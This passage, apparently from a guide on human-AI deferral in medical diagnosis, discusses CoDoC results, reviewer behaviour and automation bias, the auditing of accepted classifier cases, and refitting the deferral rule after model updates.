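In Dhaka, CoDoC improved on three of the five AI systems but gave no significant improvement for the two strongest. To find out why, Dvijotham and colleagues let a more flexible version choose up to ten separate ranges of scores to defer, and fitted it directly to the test cases. Even with this advantage, it did little better than the AI alone. The radiologists were not more accurate than the AI in any range of scores, so no rule based on the score could have helped much. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it sets up a deferral system.

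*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports a similar system for liver scarring. It found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the AI was better at diagnosing early scarring. Choosing between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74–92%.

These tests of CoDoC used recorded diagnoses. The clinicians had examined every case in their normal work, and no system had flagged any case as deferred to them.

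### How reviewers behave

Bondi and colleagues tested the effect of such a message on people looking for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. In past data, the AI was 97.2% accurate and individual volunteers were 96.1% accurate. Using the correct answer whenever either was right would have given 99.4% accuracy.

Each participant then judged 80 photographs, all of which the AI had deferred. For a quarter of the photographs, participants received no message. For the others, they were told that the AI had deferred, what it had predicted, or both. They were most accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred but didn't see its prediction. The AI's predictions were right for only half of the photographs in each class, so relying on them would have made participants less accurate.

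Telling reviewers about a deferral can also cause errors. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients based on 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. Each clinician handled three cases without AI and then six with it. A randomly assigned group of 125 clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the other 134, the system withheld the wrong predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician.

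For conditions the AI got wrong, the clinicians' treatment decisions were 62% accurate without AI and 50% accurate when they saw its predictions. Withholding the predictions recovered part of the loss. But clinicians who saw the deferral message left conditions untreated significantly more often than they had without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Before starting, they had all confirmed that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Perhaps some still took the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was unlikely.

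The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may have contributed to the difference. The experiment also used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A real companion would withhold more correct predictions and show some wrong ones, which would probably reduce the benefit.

The clinic must therefore estimate the reviewer's error rate in the cost formula from deferred cases, showing doctors the same on-screen message they will see in practice. If doctors are wrong on 5% of all photographs but on 15% of deferred ones, the threshold should be about 0.81 instead of 0.91. The clinic should also record the type of each error, because a rise in missed melanomas does much more harm than an equal rise in unnecessary removals.

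### Auditing the accepted cases

Once the system is in use, doctors check only the deferred cases, so they will miss any confident mistakes the classifier begins to make. The clinic therefore needs to audit a random sample of accepted cases.

Suppose doctors check 500 accepted diagnoses and find 15 errors. The estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 4.9%. The upper limit comes from Geifman and El-Yaniv's binomial formula with the right-hand side set to 0.025. If the clinic's target is an error rate of at most 5%, the audit narrowly confirms that the clinic meets it. If the target is 2%, the result is concerning but doesn't prove that the rate is too high.

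An ordinary review isn't accurate enough for the audit. A doctor who is wrong 5% of the time would disagree with about 24 of the 485 correct diagnoses, so false discrepancies would outnumber the 15 real errors. The audit needs a better standard, such as a biopsy where medically justified, or agreement between several specialists that is later checked against the patient's records.

The clinic can put audit cases in the doctors' normal queue without a label. This keeps doctors from treating them differently, and it shows how accurate doctors are on easy cases. But the clinic then can't tell doctors which cases the classifier deferred, which was helpful in the Serengeti experiment.

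The clinic estimates the whole system's error rate by combining the accepted and deferred cases. If it accepts the classifier's predictions on 80% of cases, with a 3% error rate, and doctors are wrong on 10% of the rest, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 10% = 4.4%. Doctors make nearly half of these errors, and a better classifier score would not remove them.

### Refitting after an update

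When the vendor updates the classifier, the clinic has to refit the companion even if average accuracy hasn't changed. Even a companion that reads only probabilities needs refitting, because the new model can make different mistakes at the same scores, though the companion may seem to work as before. Narayan and colleagues found that just fine-tuning the same small model again changed some of its answers, including a fair number of those it was most certain about.

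After an update, the record of which answers were right is out of date, but the true diagnoses are still valid. The clinic should therefore keep its labelled photographs as well as the old scores.

1. Run the new classifier on the stored photographs and record where it is right and wrong.
2. Retrain the companion, then refit its calibration on cases that played no part in the training.
3. Choose the threshold again and recompute any guarantee.
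4. Audit more accepted cases than usual in the first weeks.

Until the first three steps are complete, the clinic can keep using the old version or have doctors review everything. It also has to ask the vendor which of the stored photographs, if any, were used to train the new classifier, and leave those out.

Any rule that combines two models needs refitting when either model changes. Zhou and colleagues fit the weights of an Asymmetric Duo separately for each pair of models. CoDoC also needs refitting for a new AI system or a new hospital, but this may not take much data. When Dvijotham and colleagues moved a mammography system to an American hospital, its accuracy fell. After they refitted the deferral rule on 40 local cases, CoDoC did better than either the AI or the clinicians alone.

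A change of staff seems to matter less. In the English data, CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader whose opinions were not used to fit it. A learned rule can still go out of date if the recipients as a group become more or less accurate, so the clinic should measure their accuracy on deferred cases as regularly as it audits the accepted ones.
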